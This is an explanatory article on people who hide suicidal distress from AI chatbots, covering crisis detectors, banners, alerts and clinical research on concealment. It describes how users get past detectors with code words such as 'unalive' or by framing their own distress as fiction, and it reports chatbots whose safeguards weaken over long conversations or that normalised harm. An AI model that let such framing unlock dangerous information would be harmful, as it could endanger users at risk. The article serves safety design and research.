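# Masking real distress to avoid chatbot crisis interventions

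## How chatbots detect a crisis and what they do next

Anyone in distress or thinking about suicide can call or text 988 in the United States, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK or Ireland. People in other countries can find a helpline through the Find A Helpline directory. If the danger is immediate, they can call the local emergency number.

Masking means hiding or disguising real distress from an AI chatbot because of how one expects it to react. ChatGPT, the best-known chatbot, had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). People sometimes tell chatbots about troubles that they may tell nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (August 2026) cites a Bipartisan Policy Center survey in which three in ten adults used digital tools, including chatbots, for their mental health.

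Some of these users have suicidal ideation, the clinical term for thoughts of suicide. Ideation is passive when a person wishes to be dead and active when they think of killing themselves, with or without a plan or an intention to act. Companies have built crisis detectors into their chatbots to detect such thoughts, and California law requires a crisis protocol for companion chatbots, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. A crisis detector is whatever part of the system flags that a user may be at risk, and a crisis intervention is what the system does next. Interventions range from gentler wording to a call to the emergency services, and they differ greatly in who finds out that the user may be at risk.

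### Trained replies

Detection starts with the model that writes the answer, which developers train to reply in a particular way to messages about suicide. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that since early 2023 it has trained ChatGPT to refuse to give self-harm instructions, acknowledge the person's feelings and steer them towards help. If someone expresses suicidal intent, ChatGPT should name a crisis line. The company told NPR in August 2026 that the training also covers indirect cues and warning signs that emerge over time. In late 2025, Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* described similar training for its chatbot Claude, along with a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Google's *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) reported that the company trains its chatbot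 Gemini to direct people in an acute mental health situation to real-world help.

The user sees a reply in a more supportive tone, usually with a referral to a person or service outside the chat. Nobody else learns of it. Little more may happen, as in a death that NPR investigated. In the months before Sophie Rottenberg died in February 2025, aged 29, she told an older version of ChatGPT that she was having suicidal thoughts. It called her brave for sharing this, recommended professional help and gave her the number of the 988 line. It is unclear whether she ever contacted the line. Her parents and best friend did not know how bad things were, and her therapist did not know she was suicidal. Her case is the reverse of masking, because she told the chatbot what she hid from the people around her.

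Trained replies are less dependable in long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT might point to a hotline when someone first mentions intent but, many messages later, give an answer that violates its safeguards. Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) put the reliability of its latest models above 95% on a set of difficult long conversations. Anthropic's models also did worse in longer exchanges when the company tested them in late 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with a clear risk, but in only 86% of scenarios that ran over several turns. For the smaller Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 98.7% and 78%. The two companies' results are not comparable because each company wrote its own tests and its own definition of a good answer. Clinicians do not fully agree on that definition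 either, and those who rated responses for OpenAI reached the same verdict 71 to 77% of the time.

### Classifiers and banners

A separate classifier, a small AI model that sorts text into categories, may also check the conversation for signs of risk. OpenAI uses classifiers to block answers that break ChatGPT's safety training, with stronger protections for minors and people who have not logged in. It admitted in August 2025 that some harmful content had got through, usually because the classifier rated it as less severe than it was. Anthropic's classifier on Claude.ai responds to possible suicidal ideation and to fiction that centres on suicide or self-harm. The company's published protocol also lists requests for advice on helping someone else in distress as a trigger. Someone who presents their own situation as a story or a friend's problem may therefore still trigger the classifier.

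The user then usually sees a banner. In ChatGPT it is a small message such as "Help is available" or "Just checking in". According to the August 2026 version of OpenAI's help page *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, typed messages and web pages on screen in the company's Atlas browser can both trigger it. Claude's banner offers helplines and a tool for writing a safety plan, a short guide to one's own warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. The November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that the banner comes from a separate detection system, not from Claude. The user can dismiss it, and it does not reappear for about two hours.

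Google announced a two-stage crisis response for Gemini in April 2026. When a conversation suggests that the user needs mental health information, Gemini shows a "Help is available" module. If it detects signs of a possible suicide or self-harm crisis, it shows a card that lets the user call, text or chat with a hotline with one touch, and this option stays visible for the rest of the conversation.

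A hotline banner does not alert anyone by itself. At least in OpenAI's and Anthropic's chatbots, it does not mean that a report has been sent. Both companies state that they do not send conversations to helplines, and helpline staff cannot see the user's account. If the user contacts a helpline, a counsellor who believes that someone is in immediate danger may involve the emergency services, though usually after trying to work with the caller first.

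Character.AI, where people talk with invented characters, started with a simpler trigger. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* described a pop-up, new in October 2024, that directed users to a suicide prevention line when the system detected related keywords. By that December the company had built a separate model for teenagers, as Axios reported in *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024). Axios' *OpenAI and Character.AI tighten safety after chatbot-linked suicides* (2025) covered the company's decision to end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November 2025, regardless of what they had disclosed.

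### A change of model

Detection can also change which model answers. In September 2025 OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports OpenAI's explanation that these models apply safety guidelines more consistently. By late October OpenAI was moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

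When a chatbot detects risk, it may enter a safe-messaging mode, in which it responds more cautiously. The system can switch to a different model to do this or keep using the same one. No other person takes part in either case. The user may notice only a change in tone, which can matter to someone who had grown used to the earlier one.

### Reviewers, parents and trusted contacts

OpenAI explained in *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) that trained staff then assess flagged conversations, together with the surrounding messages and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. That statement deals mainly with violence against others. For a user in distress, staff review comes before any alert to a parent or trusted contact, so at least one stranger at the company may read the conversation.

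Parents who have linked their ChatGPT account to their teenager's have been able to receive alerts since September 2025. The alerts go out by email, text message or push notification when the system and the reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. Parents cannot read the conversations. By August 2026, OpenAI was extending the alerts from self-harm to disordered eating, according to Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*.

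OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature, available to adults since May 2026, that can alert someone the user trusts. The user nominates one adult, who must accept within a week. If automated monitoring later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team then reviews the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message. Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk* reported that this message says the user "may be going through a difficult time" and asks the contact to check in. The contact learns that self-harm or suicide came up but does not see a transcript.

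The warning that a user's words might reach a friend comes before the review, so users can receive it even in cases the reviewers later dismiss.

Few people may receive that warning, since OpenAI has no contact to notify unless the user has enrolled. NPR (2026) looked for the feature in September and found no mention of it when a colleague set up a new account. When asked about it directly, the chatbot at first suggested that she was thinking of another app. The feature did not work in voice conversations. OpenAI reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

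Meta chose a lower threshold for teenagers. Its *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) announced in July that parents who use Instagram's supervision tools would receive alerts in the US, UK, Australia and Canada, and in other countries by the end of the year. A dedicated AI system looks for conversations in which a teenager refers to hurting themselves, even subtly, and staff check every flagged chat before an alert goes out. Meta alerts the parent even when the teenager's intent is ambiguous, and accepts that some alerts will be unnecessary.

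An alert system can also fail to notify parents. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 11 October 2026) covered a report of such a failure. Teenagers may therefore fear an alert that is never sent, and their parents may be relying on it.

### Police and emergency services

OpenAI's position on contacting the police has depended on who is in danger. In August 2025 it said it might refer imminent threats to other people to law enforcement, but was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. That autumn its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it might be "very reasonable" to call the authorities when a young person seriously discusses suicide and the company cannot reach the parents. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* noted that no written policy existed at that point. In an April 2026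 statement, the company again committed to notifying police of an imminent and credible risk to others. For people at risk of self-harm, the statement mentions crisis resources, alerts to parents and advice to seek emergency help, but not referral to police.

In July 2026 Meta was building a system to alert emergency services when an adult's or teenager's conversation with Meta AI suggests an imminent risk of suicide. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and counted more than 19,000 such referrals in 2025. These referrals can lead to first responders carrying out a wellness check, so people could come to fear that speaking openly to Meta AI will bring an unannounced visit from the police.

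Anthropic's protocol describes banners and referrals but no alerts to relatives or police. It mentions internal procedures for concerns that reach the company in other ways, such as a report from another person, but does not specify what action these may lead to.

### How many people, and how many a detector finds

The usual figure for the scale of the problem comes from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. In August 2026, NPR applied that share to 900 million users to get more than 1.35 million people a week, and it was still using the same OpenAI data in September. The calculation assumes that the share had not changed since October 2025. OpenAI called its estimate initial and warned that it could change materially, because small differences in measurement affect the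 result when events are this rare.

The estimate covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, so it leaves out passive ideation and anything a user merely hints at. OpenAI also gives a broader figure for messages, 0.05% of which contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. Neither figure can include people who don't bring up the subject at all.

A detector's sensitivity is the share of at-risk people it flags. A false alarm is a flag on someone who is not at risk. The numbers below are a made-up example for a service with 100,000 users.

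| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly at risk | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Not at risk | 998 | 98,802 | 99,800 |
| Total | 1,158 | 98,842 | 100,000 |

The detector flags 160 of the 200 people at risk, a sensitivity of 80%. It wrongly flags only 1% of the people who are not at risk, but there are so many of them that 998 of the 1,158 flags, or 86%, are false alarms. OpenAI compares this to medical tests for rare diseases, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company could require stronger evidence before each flag. If that cut the false alarms to 100 but lowered the sensitivity to 50%, the detector would miss 100 people at risk instead of 40.

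The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what a flag triggers. Anthropic would rather show its banner to someone who does not need it than miss someone who does, and a user can dismiss an unneeded banner with a click. An unneeded alert to a parent does far more harm, which is a good reason for Meta and OpenAI to have staff review flagged conversations first. Those reviewers can weed out false alarms, but they cannot identify the 40 people in the table whom the detector missed, because they never receive those conversations.

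The 80% figure also can't be used to tell who the 40 missed people are. They could be a random fifth of the people at risk, or they could be mostly people who avoid describing their distress in plain words. A company's own measurements may not answer this either. OpenAI defines recall as the fraction of unsafe conversations that its system detects. A person at risk who spends the week asking only about homework has had no unsafe conversation, so recall could be 100% even though the detector missed that person.

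## What counts as masking distress

A person using a chatbot is masking distress if they are at risk of suicide or self-harm and they change or hold back signs of that risk because of how they expect the system to react. Someone at risk who asks only about homework may or may not be masking, depending on why they didn't mention their distress.

The opposite of masking is open disclosure, in which people state suicidal thoughts, self-harm or acute distress plainly and as their own. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) gives 15 examples, which clinicians developed as opening lines for simulated users. They range from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act. One from the middle of the range is "I have thought about killing myself".

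### The three conditions

The first condition, real distress, excludes people who only want to get past a filter. A novelist who is tired of helpline banners may avoid the word "suicide" when asking about a plot. A teenager may disguise a dark joke to avoid triggering an alert to a parent. Both change their wording because of the reaction they expect, but neither is hiding distress, and counting them would overstate how many people need help. Passive suicidal ideation is enough to meet the condition.

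The second condition excludes people who dread the hotline message but tell the chatbot everything anyway. Masking counts even when it fails. Someone who writes "unalive" to get past a detector is still masking distress if the detector recognises the word.

The third condition is the hardest to establish, because people keep quiet for many reasons. Spears, Shin and Cha (2025), in *Characterizing Silence*, surveyed 154 American adolescents who had experienced suicidal thoughts or behaviour and had kept this from someone close to them. The adolescents rated possible reasons from 0 to 4. Self-reliance averaged 2.64, fear of a negative reaction 2.41, and resistance to intervention 1.49. *Non-disclosing youth* found similarly varied reasons among young people who had not told a mental health professional, including doubts about confidentiality (133 people) and a belief that the thoughts would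 pass (80 people).

Hiding distress counts as masking if the expected reaction is at least one of the reasons for it. A teenager who stays silent only because they want to handle the problem alone is not masking. If that silence counted, a developer might expect a gentler crisis intervention to end it, when it would probably change nothing for this teenager. The definition allows for several reasons because they can overlap. In the survey by Spears and colleagues, adolescents who scored high on self-reliance also tended to score high on fear of a negative reaction.

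Hiding distress to avoid an intervention also counts as masking when the person is wrong to expect one. In *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, Knorr and Ammerman (2025) studied people with recent suicidal thoughts, who rated those thoughts on their phones three times a day for 30 days. The researchers explained that survey answers alone would not bring the emergency services. But at least half of the participants who had considered hiding or playing down their thoughts said that fear of a welfare check was one reason. An adult who hides suicidal thoughts from ChatGPT for fear that it will alert the police is also masking, even though OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police.

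Hiding distress counts as masking only when the person fears a reaction from the system. A boy who softens a message because the chatbot might alert his mother is masking, but he isn't if he softens it because she might pick up his phone.

### Indirect language that is not masking

Social media users popularised "unalive" to avoid automated moderation, but many people now use it out of habit, and a child who knows no other word for suicide is not using it to replace one. McMillan (2024), in *From ‘unalive’ to ‘Let’s go Brandon’*, spoke to a New Jersey teacher whose pupils say they feel "unalive" when someone takes their phones away. They are learning English as a second language and may never have heard the word "suicide". In Illinois Public Media's *From ‘cool’ to ‘selfie’ to ‘slay’*, the linguist Adam Aleksic explains that some children learn "unalive" before "suicide". He also mentions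 a Seattle museum that used it in a text about the musician Kurt Cobain's death.

Words for suicide can also have nothing to do with risk. *Harmful Suicide Content Detection* (2024) describes Korean posts that use them with pictures of food or celebrities to mean dying of happiness. People who are not at risk themselves may also avoid the word "suicide" because it is painful. Some of the relatives interviewed for *Words Left Unspoken*, who were all supporting someone who had survived a suicide attempt, never used it.

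Cultural and religious idioms are harder for a chatbot, because the speaker may really be at risk. *TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) lists "I'm ready to go home" among the expressions whose meaning chatbots can miss. Someone who has always heard death described this way may think they have spoken plainly.

Other people cannot put their feelings into words. Hemming, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the association between alexithymia and suicide*, found that difficulty identifying and describing feelings is associated with suicidal ideation. Two of the TikTok creators studied by Roske, Ragnini and colleagues (2026), in *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems*, said they told their therapists nothing because they did not know what they were feeling. Others struggle to talk about themselves directly. The young women interviewed for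 *On the margins of suicide* knew what the research was about, yet they kept talking about other people and seemed to find it easier to describe their own experiences in metaphors.

A denial can also be sincere. Rudd and Bryan (2022), in *Finding Effective and Efficient Ways to Integrate Research Advances*, point out that some patients accurately deny suicidal thoughts that then return very quickly, often with little warning. A truthful "no" to a chatbot at noon may be out of date by evening. Even a clinician who knows the patient may be unable to tell such a denial from concealment. In *Predicting short-term suicide risk*, a psychiatrist looks back at 12 patients who died by suicide, most of whom had reassured him that they were safe. Half had shown marked swings in intent, with short spells of apparent improvement in which they denied suicidal ideas. Some of those denials may have been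 true at the time.

None of these people is masking distress, but those at risk need help as much as people who mask it. A developer can train a detector on more idioms or have the chatbot ask again later. Making the crisis intervention less alarming would not help much here, because these people did not use indirect language out of fear of it.

### Four forms

The simplest form of masking is replacing an explicit term with a code word, an altered spelling or an emoji. *Digital mental health and hidden support*, a study of self-harm communities on TikTok, suggests that coded language may help users avoid detection and also show that they belong to the group.

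In hypothetical framing, people present their own distress as someone else's, such as a character's, a friend's or that of participants in an imaginary study. One survey respondent in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) asked a chatbot about herself this way, asking how to tell whether "a 41 year old woman" had undiagnosed bipolar disorder. The paper does not give her reason for phrasing it that way, so her question resembles masking but may not meet the definition.

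People can understate their distress by admitting to less than they feel, or conceal it by leaving it out or denying it. Knorr and Ammerman measured both, calling the first underreporting. In their study, participants who rated any suicidal thoughts at 2 or more out of 5 saw a reminder of crisis resources on their phone. If they rated active thoughts at 3 or more, a researcher would try to call them. Someone whose honest rating of active thoughts was 4 could therefore avoid the call by entering 2. Of the 81 participants who remembered having suicidal thoughts while filling in a survey, 48 (59%) admitted having understated or concealed them at least once, and 26 had done so repeatedly. The most common reason for considering it was to avoid contact with the researchers.

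People can mask distress by not mentioning it while appearing to cooperate. *When the clinician becomes the manager* describes patients who stay in treatment and complete a safety plan while hiding their intention to die. A chatbot user could likewise talk every night about sleep and work without mentioning suicide. Such silence may leave a detector no evidence of distress, unlike substituted words or hypothetical framing.

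### Two aims

Some people mask their distress so they can keep talking. They want to describe a terrible night without the chatbot giving them a hotline number, taking a stiffer tone or alerting a parent. Others mask it to get information that the chatbot would withhold from someone at risk because the information could make a suicide attempt easier. The same person may have both aims in one evening.

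It is unclear how common either aim is. The closest evidence is a survey by Ajmani and colleagues of 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. Of these, 44% vented and 11% looked for facts about symptoms. But the researchers did not ask about masking, and a question about symptoms is very different from a request for dangerous information.

A chatbot can safely give people with the first aim most of what they want. It can stay in the conversation, ask how serious things are and offer a referral without changing the subject. Users have less reason to mask their distress if they find that being honest does not end the conversation.

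Someone who wants dangerous information may mask their distress to avoid a refusal. The chatbot could remove that reason for masking only by giving them the information, which might lead to their death. It therefore has to keep refusing, whatever story comes with the request, but it can still be kind and keep talking.

A chatbot often cannot tell which aim a user has. The sensible default is then to continue the conversation but withhold the information. A real novelist may lose some technical detail, but that harm is small compared with the harm of giving the information to someone who is masking distress.

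### Six messages

The messages below are invented, and so are the people who send them. The middle column contains facts that the chatbot does not have.

| Message | Who sends it | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "Failed my driving test again. Unalive me." | A 17-year-old who is annoyed but not at risk | Not masking, because there is no risk to hide |
| 2. "I keep thinking about unaliving myself. Not using the real word, I don't want the hotline message." | A student with active suicidal ideation | Masking by substituted words, in order to go on talking |
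| 3. "I'm tired, and I'm ready for the Lord to take me." | A woman of 80 who wishes to be dead and would say it the same way at church | Not masking, because she has disguised nothing |
| 4. "Bit flat this week, nothing major. Can you help me write to my landlord?" | A man who thought about killing himself last night and is afraid that the chatbot will alert his brother | Masking by understatement |
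| 5. "The woman in my story wants to die and has told nobody. What is she feeling tonight?" | A novelist who is not at risk | Not masking, because the question is what it appears to be |
| 6. "The woman in my story wants to die and has told nobody. What is she feeling tonight?" | A woman who is describing herself and expects a helpline banner if she writes "I" | Masking by hypothetical framing, in order to go on talking |

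A simple word list would flag both message 1 and message 2. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* included "unalive" in its list of terms but had to count some other words only in combination to reduce false alarms. Message 2 is easy for a human reader because the student explains the disguise, which few people who mask distress will do.

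Message 4 contains almost nothing to detect. The man's fear matters only for deciding whether he is masking, since he would need help just as much if he had played things down out of habit. The woman who sends message 3 needs help just as much, although she is not masking.

Messages 5 and 6 are identical, so no detector can tell them apart from the text alone. Flagging both would give the novelist a false alarm, while ignoring both would miss the woman at risk. A third person, also at risk, could send the same words because she finds it easier to speak through a character. She would not be masking, because she gave no thought to what the chatbot might do.

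Other messages in the conversation can help show whether any of the story is about the user. The user may have mentioned a publisher last week, or may slip from "she" to "I" ten minutes later. The chatbot can also ask, although someone who is masking may well say no.

Researchers face the same difficulty. They can count coded words or fictional scenarios in chat logs, but that doesn't show how many people were masking. To find out, they have to ask, as Knorr and Ammerman did after the 30 days. Their figure of 59% may be too low, because some participants who hid their thoughts during the study may not have admitted it afterwards.

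## Why people at risk conceal it

People hid suicidal thoughts from doctors, therapists and relatives long before chatbots existed. Clinical researchers have measured how often this happens and asked patients why. Their findings are the best available guide to why chatbot users might mask distress, although the studies cover concealment from people, some of whom could have a patient taken to hospital.

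### How many people tell anyone

*Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours* (Hallford, Rusanov and colleagues, 2023) pooled 94 samples covering just over a million people who had thought about suicide, attempted it or died by it. About 46% had told another person about it. The share varied widely between samples, and the researchers would expect it to be between 12% and 82% in a new sample. In an article for The Conversation, Hallford gave a lower estimate of 38% for people who had suicidal thoughts or behaviour in the past month.

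Individual surveys differ just as much. Rodriguez, Bandel and colleagues (2024), in *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults*, surveyed 1,074 adults in five US states who had ever had suicidal thoughts, and 76% had told someone. Black and Hispanic respondents were less likely than white respondents to have told anyone, after accounting for income and education. In *Suicidal ideation disclosure*, an Australian survey of social media users, 39% had told nobody.

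*Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies that recorded whether people had expressed suicidal thoughts and whether they later died by suicide. Of the 4.7 million people in these studies, 5,811 died by suicide. An estimated 41% of those who died had expressed suicidal thoughts when assessed earlier. The figure was 46% among current and former psychiatric patients and 22% in other settings, which included general practice, the armed forces and prisons.

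The other 59% were not necessarily hiding suicidal thoughts. The studies recorded such thoughts at the start of a follow-up that often lasted years, and McHugh and colleagues think it likely that people who had expressed none developed them closer to their death. *Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation* (Richards and colleagues, 2019) cites research with a shorter gap and a smaller figure. About a quarter of the suicide attempts made within a week of completing a depression questionnaire were by patients who had answered "not at all" when asked about thoughts of death or self-harm. Attempts and deaths are different outcomes, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but timing probably explains a good part of the 59%.

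### What patients are afraid of

Richards and colleagues also interviewed 26 adults in Washington State who had given that same answer and then attempted suicide within 60 days. Many said their "no" had been true when they gave it. Ten had been drinking at the time of the attempt, and several described unplanned attempts. A few said the question did not fit what they were feeling. Similarly, some participants in *I just held it to myself*, a study of suicidal thoughts around pregnancy and birth, had denied being suicidal because the word seemed too intense for what they were going through.

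Other patients in Washington knew they were suicidal and chose not to say so. They feared stigma, an overreaction or losing control over what happened next. One man said of his therapist, "I didn't know if she'd call my wife or what she'd do." Another patient did not want people to start watching them closely again.

People who disclose distress may expect to lose privacy, liberty, a relationship or the conversation itself. Therapy patients appear to fear the loss of liberty most. Blanchard and Farber (2020), in *It is never okay to talk about suicide*, asked 66 clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist to explain why in short written answers. Seventy per cent feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all involuntary hospitalisation, which they thought might follow even if they admitted only to mild suicidal thoughts. Shame and embarrassment mattered too, but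 less. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalisation were reduced or controlled.

All 66 had already concealed their thoughts, so the 70% does not describe therapy patients in general. The sample in Blanchard's doctoral dissertation on concealment in therapy also had too few men and minority clients. Concealment itself seems common, however. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy cites an earlier finding by Blanchard and Farber that 31% of therapy patients had lied to or misled their therapist about suicidal thoughts at least once.

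Blanchard and Farber suspect that some clients have exaggerated ideas of what disclosure leads to, and recommend explaining clearly what would trigger hospitalisation. That should help people whose fears are mistaken, but it can do less for those who know what will happen and don't want it. In Knorr and Ammerman's phone survey study, the researchers explained their safety procedure in detail beforehand. Over the month they carried out 78 risk check-ins with 33 participants, and none led to police involvement or a hospital admission. Even so, about a third of the participants who had thought about hiding or playing down their suicidal thoughts gave fear of involuntary hospitalisation as a reason. Far more, between 70% and 80%, did not want the researchers to contact them. They were right to expect contact, so better information would not have removed their reason for hiding.

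The same participants disagreed about what would make honesty easier. Of the 43 who offered a suggestion, 23 said they would be fully comfortable only without some of the safety procedures, such as the check-in or the possibility of a police visit. But seven said that information about mental health resources encouraged them to answer truthfully, and three felt more comfortable knowing that someone would check in. An intervention that discourages some people from being honest can therefore reassure others, who would lose that reassurance if it were removed for everyone.

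People also weigh these risks against a benefit they may expect to be small. Rodriguez and colleagues asked American adults how much it had helped to confide in each kind of person, from partners and parents to doctors and hotlines. On average, they rated most of them as neither helpful nor harmful. Someone who confided once and found it didn't help may see little reason to risk a hospital stay or frightening their spouse by doing it again.

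Some people also decide to speak and then can't. The Australian National University's *Why don't we talk about suicide* (2026) describes someone who books a doctor's appointment to talk about suicide, rehearses the words in the waiting room and ends up mentioning headaches and poor sleep. A chatbot user can similarly type a sentence and then delete it.

### Whether people at greater risk say less

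In surveys, people at higher risk of suicide have generally been more likely to tell someone about their suicidal thoughts. Help negation, the tendency of people with more severe suicidal thoughts to be less willing to seek help, therefore does not seem to apply to disclosure in the same way. In the American survey, people who had attempted suicide had nearly twice the odds of having told someone, although the margin of error was wide enough to allow for almost no difference. In the Australian survey, people with more severe thoughts or a recent attempt were also more likely to have told someone. *Non-disclosing youth* surveyed 513 young people who had all been in therapy, and 39% had never told their clinician about their suicidal thoughts. Those who had told their clinician tended to have more severe thoughts and were more likely to have attempted suicide, though the link with severity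 was weak.

These results do not rule out help negation, because having told someone in the past does not mean a person is willing to seek help now. Someone may have told a friend five years ago and be hiding a worse crisis today. People with a long and severe history have also had more occasions to tell someone, and an attempt can reveal their distress whether or not they wanted that.

The surveys also exclude people who died by suicide. Hallford and colleagues found that disclosure was less common among these people than in community samples, which fits the idea that people at the highest risk disclose less. But the comparison may miss some disclosures, because researchers cannot ask the dead whom they told, and a conversation with a friend may be unknown to relatives and absent from medical records. The evidence does not show whether concealment rises with risk, and a developer cannot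 safely assume either way.

### Why people tell a screen more

People sometimes report suicidal thoughts to a device but deny them to a person. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* describes a study in which nearly 60% of those who had reported suicidal thoughts on an app denied having them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. Some of those thoughts may have passed, but an expert quoted in the article blamed the way professionals talk to patients. Hallford and colleagues also found that people disclosed more in writing online than aloud, though people who write about suicide online may already be more willing to disclose.

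People who type don't have to see the listener's face or say the words aloud. One of the patients in Washington avoided the subject because they were "really bad with words" and got flustered when anxious. Typing could make it easier for someone like that to be honest, even if the same people eventually read the answer.

That can't be the whole explanation, because participants in the study by Knorr and Ammerman were also typing into a phone, and many still hid or understated their suicidal thoughts, knowing that a high enough score would bring a call. Most likely, a screen spares people the embarrassment of being seen but does little to protect them from the consequences of being found out. To test this properly, researchers would have to keep the screen the same and change only who sees the answers.

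People may find it easier to confide in a chatbot than in a person, but only as long as doing so has few consequences. Someone who confides in ChatGPT partly because it is not a person may become more guarded after learning that staff can review flagged conversations.

### Why people in distress choose a chatbot

Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, asked people with mental health problems why they had turned to AI. They first collected 3.3 million Reddit posts from 33 communities, written between January 2023 and January 2026. They used a language model to help narrow these to 2,008 posts that seemed to mention both AI use and severe distress. They then used 230 of those posts to develop categories for what led people to use AI, what the chatbot did and what happened as a result.

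Three of the researchers then checked the categories on 100 posts and often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.56 for the broad categories and 0.48 for the finer ones, where 1 is perfect agreement. The Reddit work is therefore more useful for developing survey questions than for measuring how common anything is.

The survey included 202 American adults who had a recent mental health problem and had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year. Of these, 51.5% had experienced suicidal ideation in that year. Respondents could choose more than one reason for turning to AI.

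| Reason for turning to AI | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Did not want to burden or worry another person | 62.4% |
| Worried about judgement or misunderstanding | 53.0% |
| Had no one they trusted to talk to | 40.1% |
| Could not afford professional support | 30.7% |
| Could not get professional support soon enough | 29.2% |
| Did not think the concern was serious enough for professional help | 27.7% |
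| Feared what might happen if they told a professional | 21.3% |

About 71% of these people were already in therapy, taking psychiatric medication or both, so for many of them the chatbot was not a substitute for a therapist they couldn't get. When the researchers asked for the most important reason, 49% named a concern about other people, such as burdening them or being judged. Only 18.8% named cost or availability, and 5.9% named distrust or fear of the health system. The survey offered more answer options about relationships than about access, which may have widened the gap.

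Fear of what a professional might do was much less common among these AI users than among the clients studied by Blanchard and Farber. The two groups answered different questions, and nearly half of the AI users had not been suicidal in the past year. Still, the difference suggests that fear of hospitalization may not be the main reason for every kind of concealment. The fear can have a very concrete basis. One participant cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and knew that nobody would be there to watch him if the participant was hospitalized.

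These reasons for turning to a chatbot also suggest which crisis interventions would put people off. A hotline banner doesn't worry anyone the user knows, but an alert to a trusted contact does, however kindly OpenAI words it, and 62.4% of the participants were trying to avoid that. The caregiver might accept such an alert but dread the calls to emergency services that Meta is planning. Disclosure may fall most when an intervention matches the user's own fear, though no one has yet tested this.

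Telling a chatbot also carried risks. Participants with and without suicidal ideation reported similar benefits, but those with ideation reported more harm. Over half of all participants reported that the AI had made something harmful seem normal, discouraged them from talking to other people or reinforced an unfounded belief. The share was 67% among people with active suicidal thoughts and 44% among those without. The survey cannot show whether the chatbots responded worse to people at risk or whether those people brought them harder conversations.

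About one in six participants said AI was their only support, and 70% of that group had experienced suicidal ideation in the past year. If they began to mask their distress from the chatbot too, perhaps no one would know about it.

### What people at risk want the chatbot to do

Varadarajan and colleagues then showed participants an explicit statement of suicidal thoughts and asked them to rank six possible AI replies. Three replies kept the conversation going or adapted to the user, and the other three gave crisis resources or handed the user over to a person. Overall, participants most favoured the reply that acknowledged what the user had said and then showed standard crisis resources. They were divided on an immediate connection to a human, with 21.8% ranking it first and 24.8% last.

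The researchers scored each ranking by subtracting the average rank of the three replies with resources or a handoff from the average rank of the other three. Scores can range from −3 to +3, and a positive score means the person preferred resources or a handoff.

| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| No suicidal ideation in the past year | +1.30 |
| Any suicidal ideation in the past year | +0.54 |
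| Two or more markers of risk | +0.07 |

People at higher risk were less keen on resources and handoffs, as help negation would predict. But the highest-risk group's average score was +0.07, which is almost exactly neutral and doesn't show that the group rejected help. That average could also come from a mix of people who strongly wanted a handoff and people who wanted to avoid one. The sample as a whole rated it important for AI to detect a crisis (4.16 out of 5), so many participants seem to want the chatbot to notice, even if they disagree about what should happen next.

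The scores measure preference and are not direct evidence of masking. The survey did not establish whether anyone had hidden suicidal thoughts from a chatbot. People may speak openly despite disliking handoffs, or go quiet in a real situation despite approving of them in principle. Participants also ranked replies to a hypothetical message, and all of them had already chosen AI for support. The survey therefore missed people who trust chatbots too little to confide in them, and they may be the most likely to mask.

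People who dislike a handoff may still accept other human contact. Survey participants whose chatbot had suggested a friend, relative or peer were more likely to report contacting someone they trusted, while suggestions of professional help had no detectable link to contacting anyone. The survey can't establish that the suggestion caused the contact, but people who fear being a burden may still reach out if the step is small enough.

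### Sophie Rottenberg and the choice of listener

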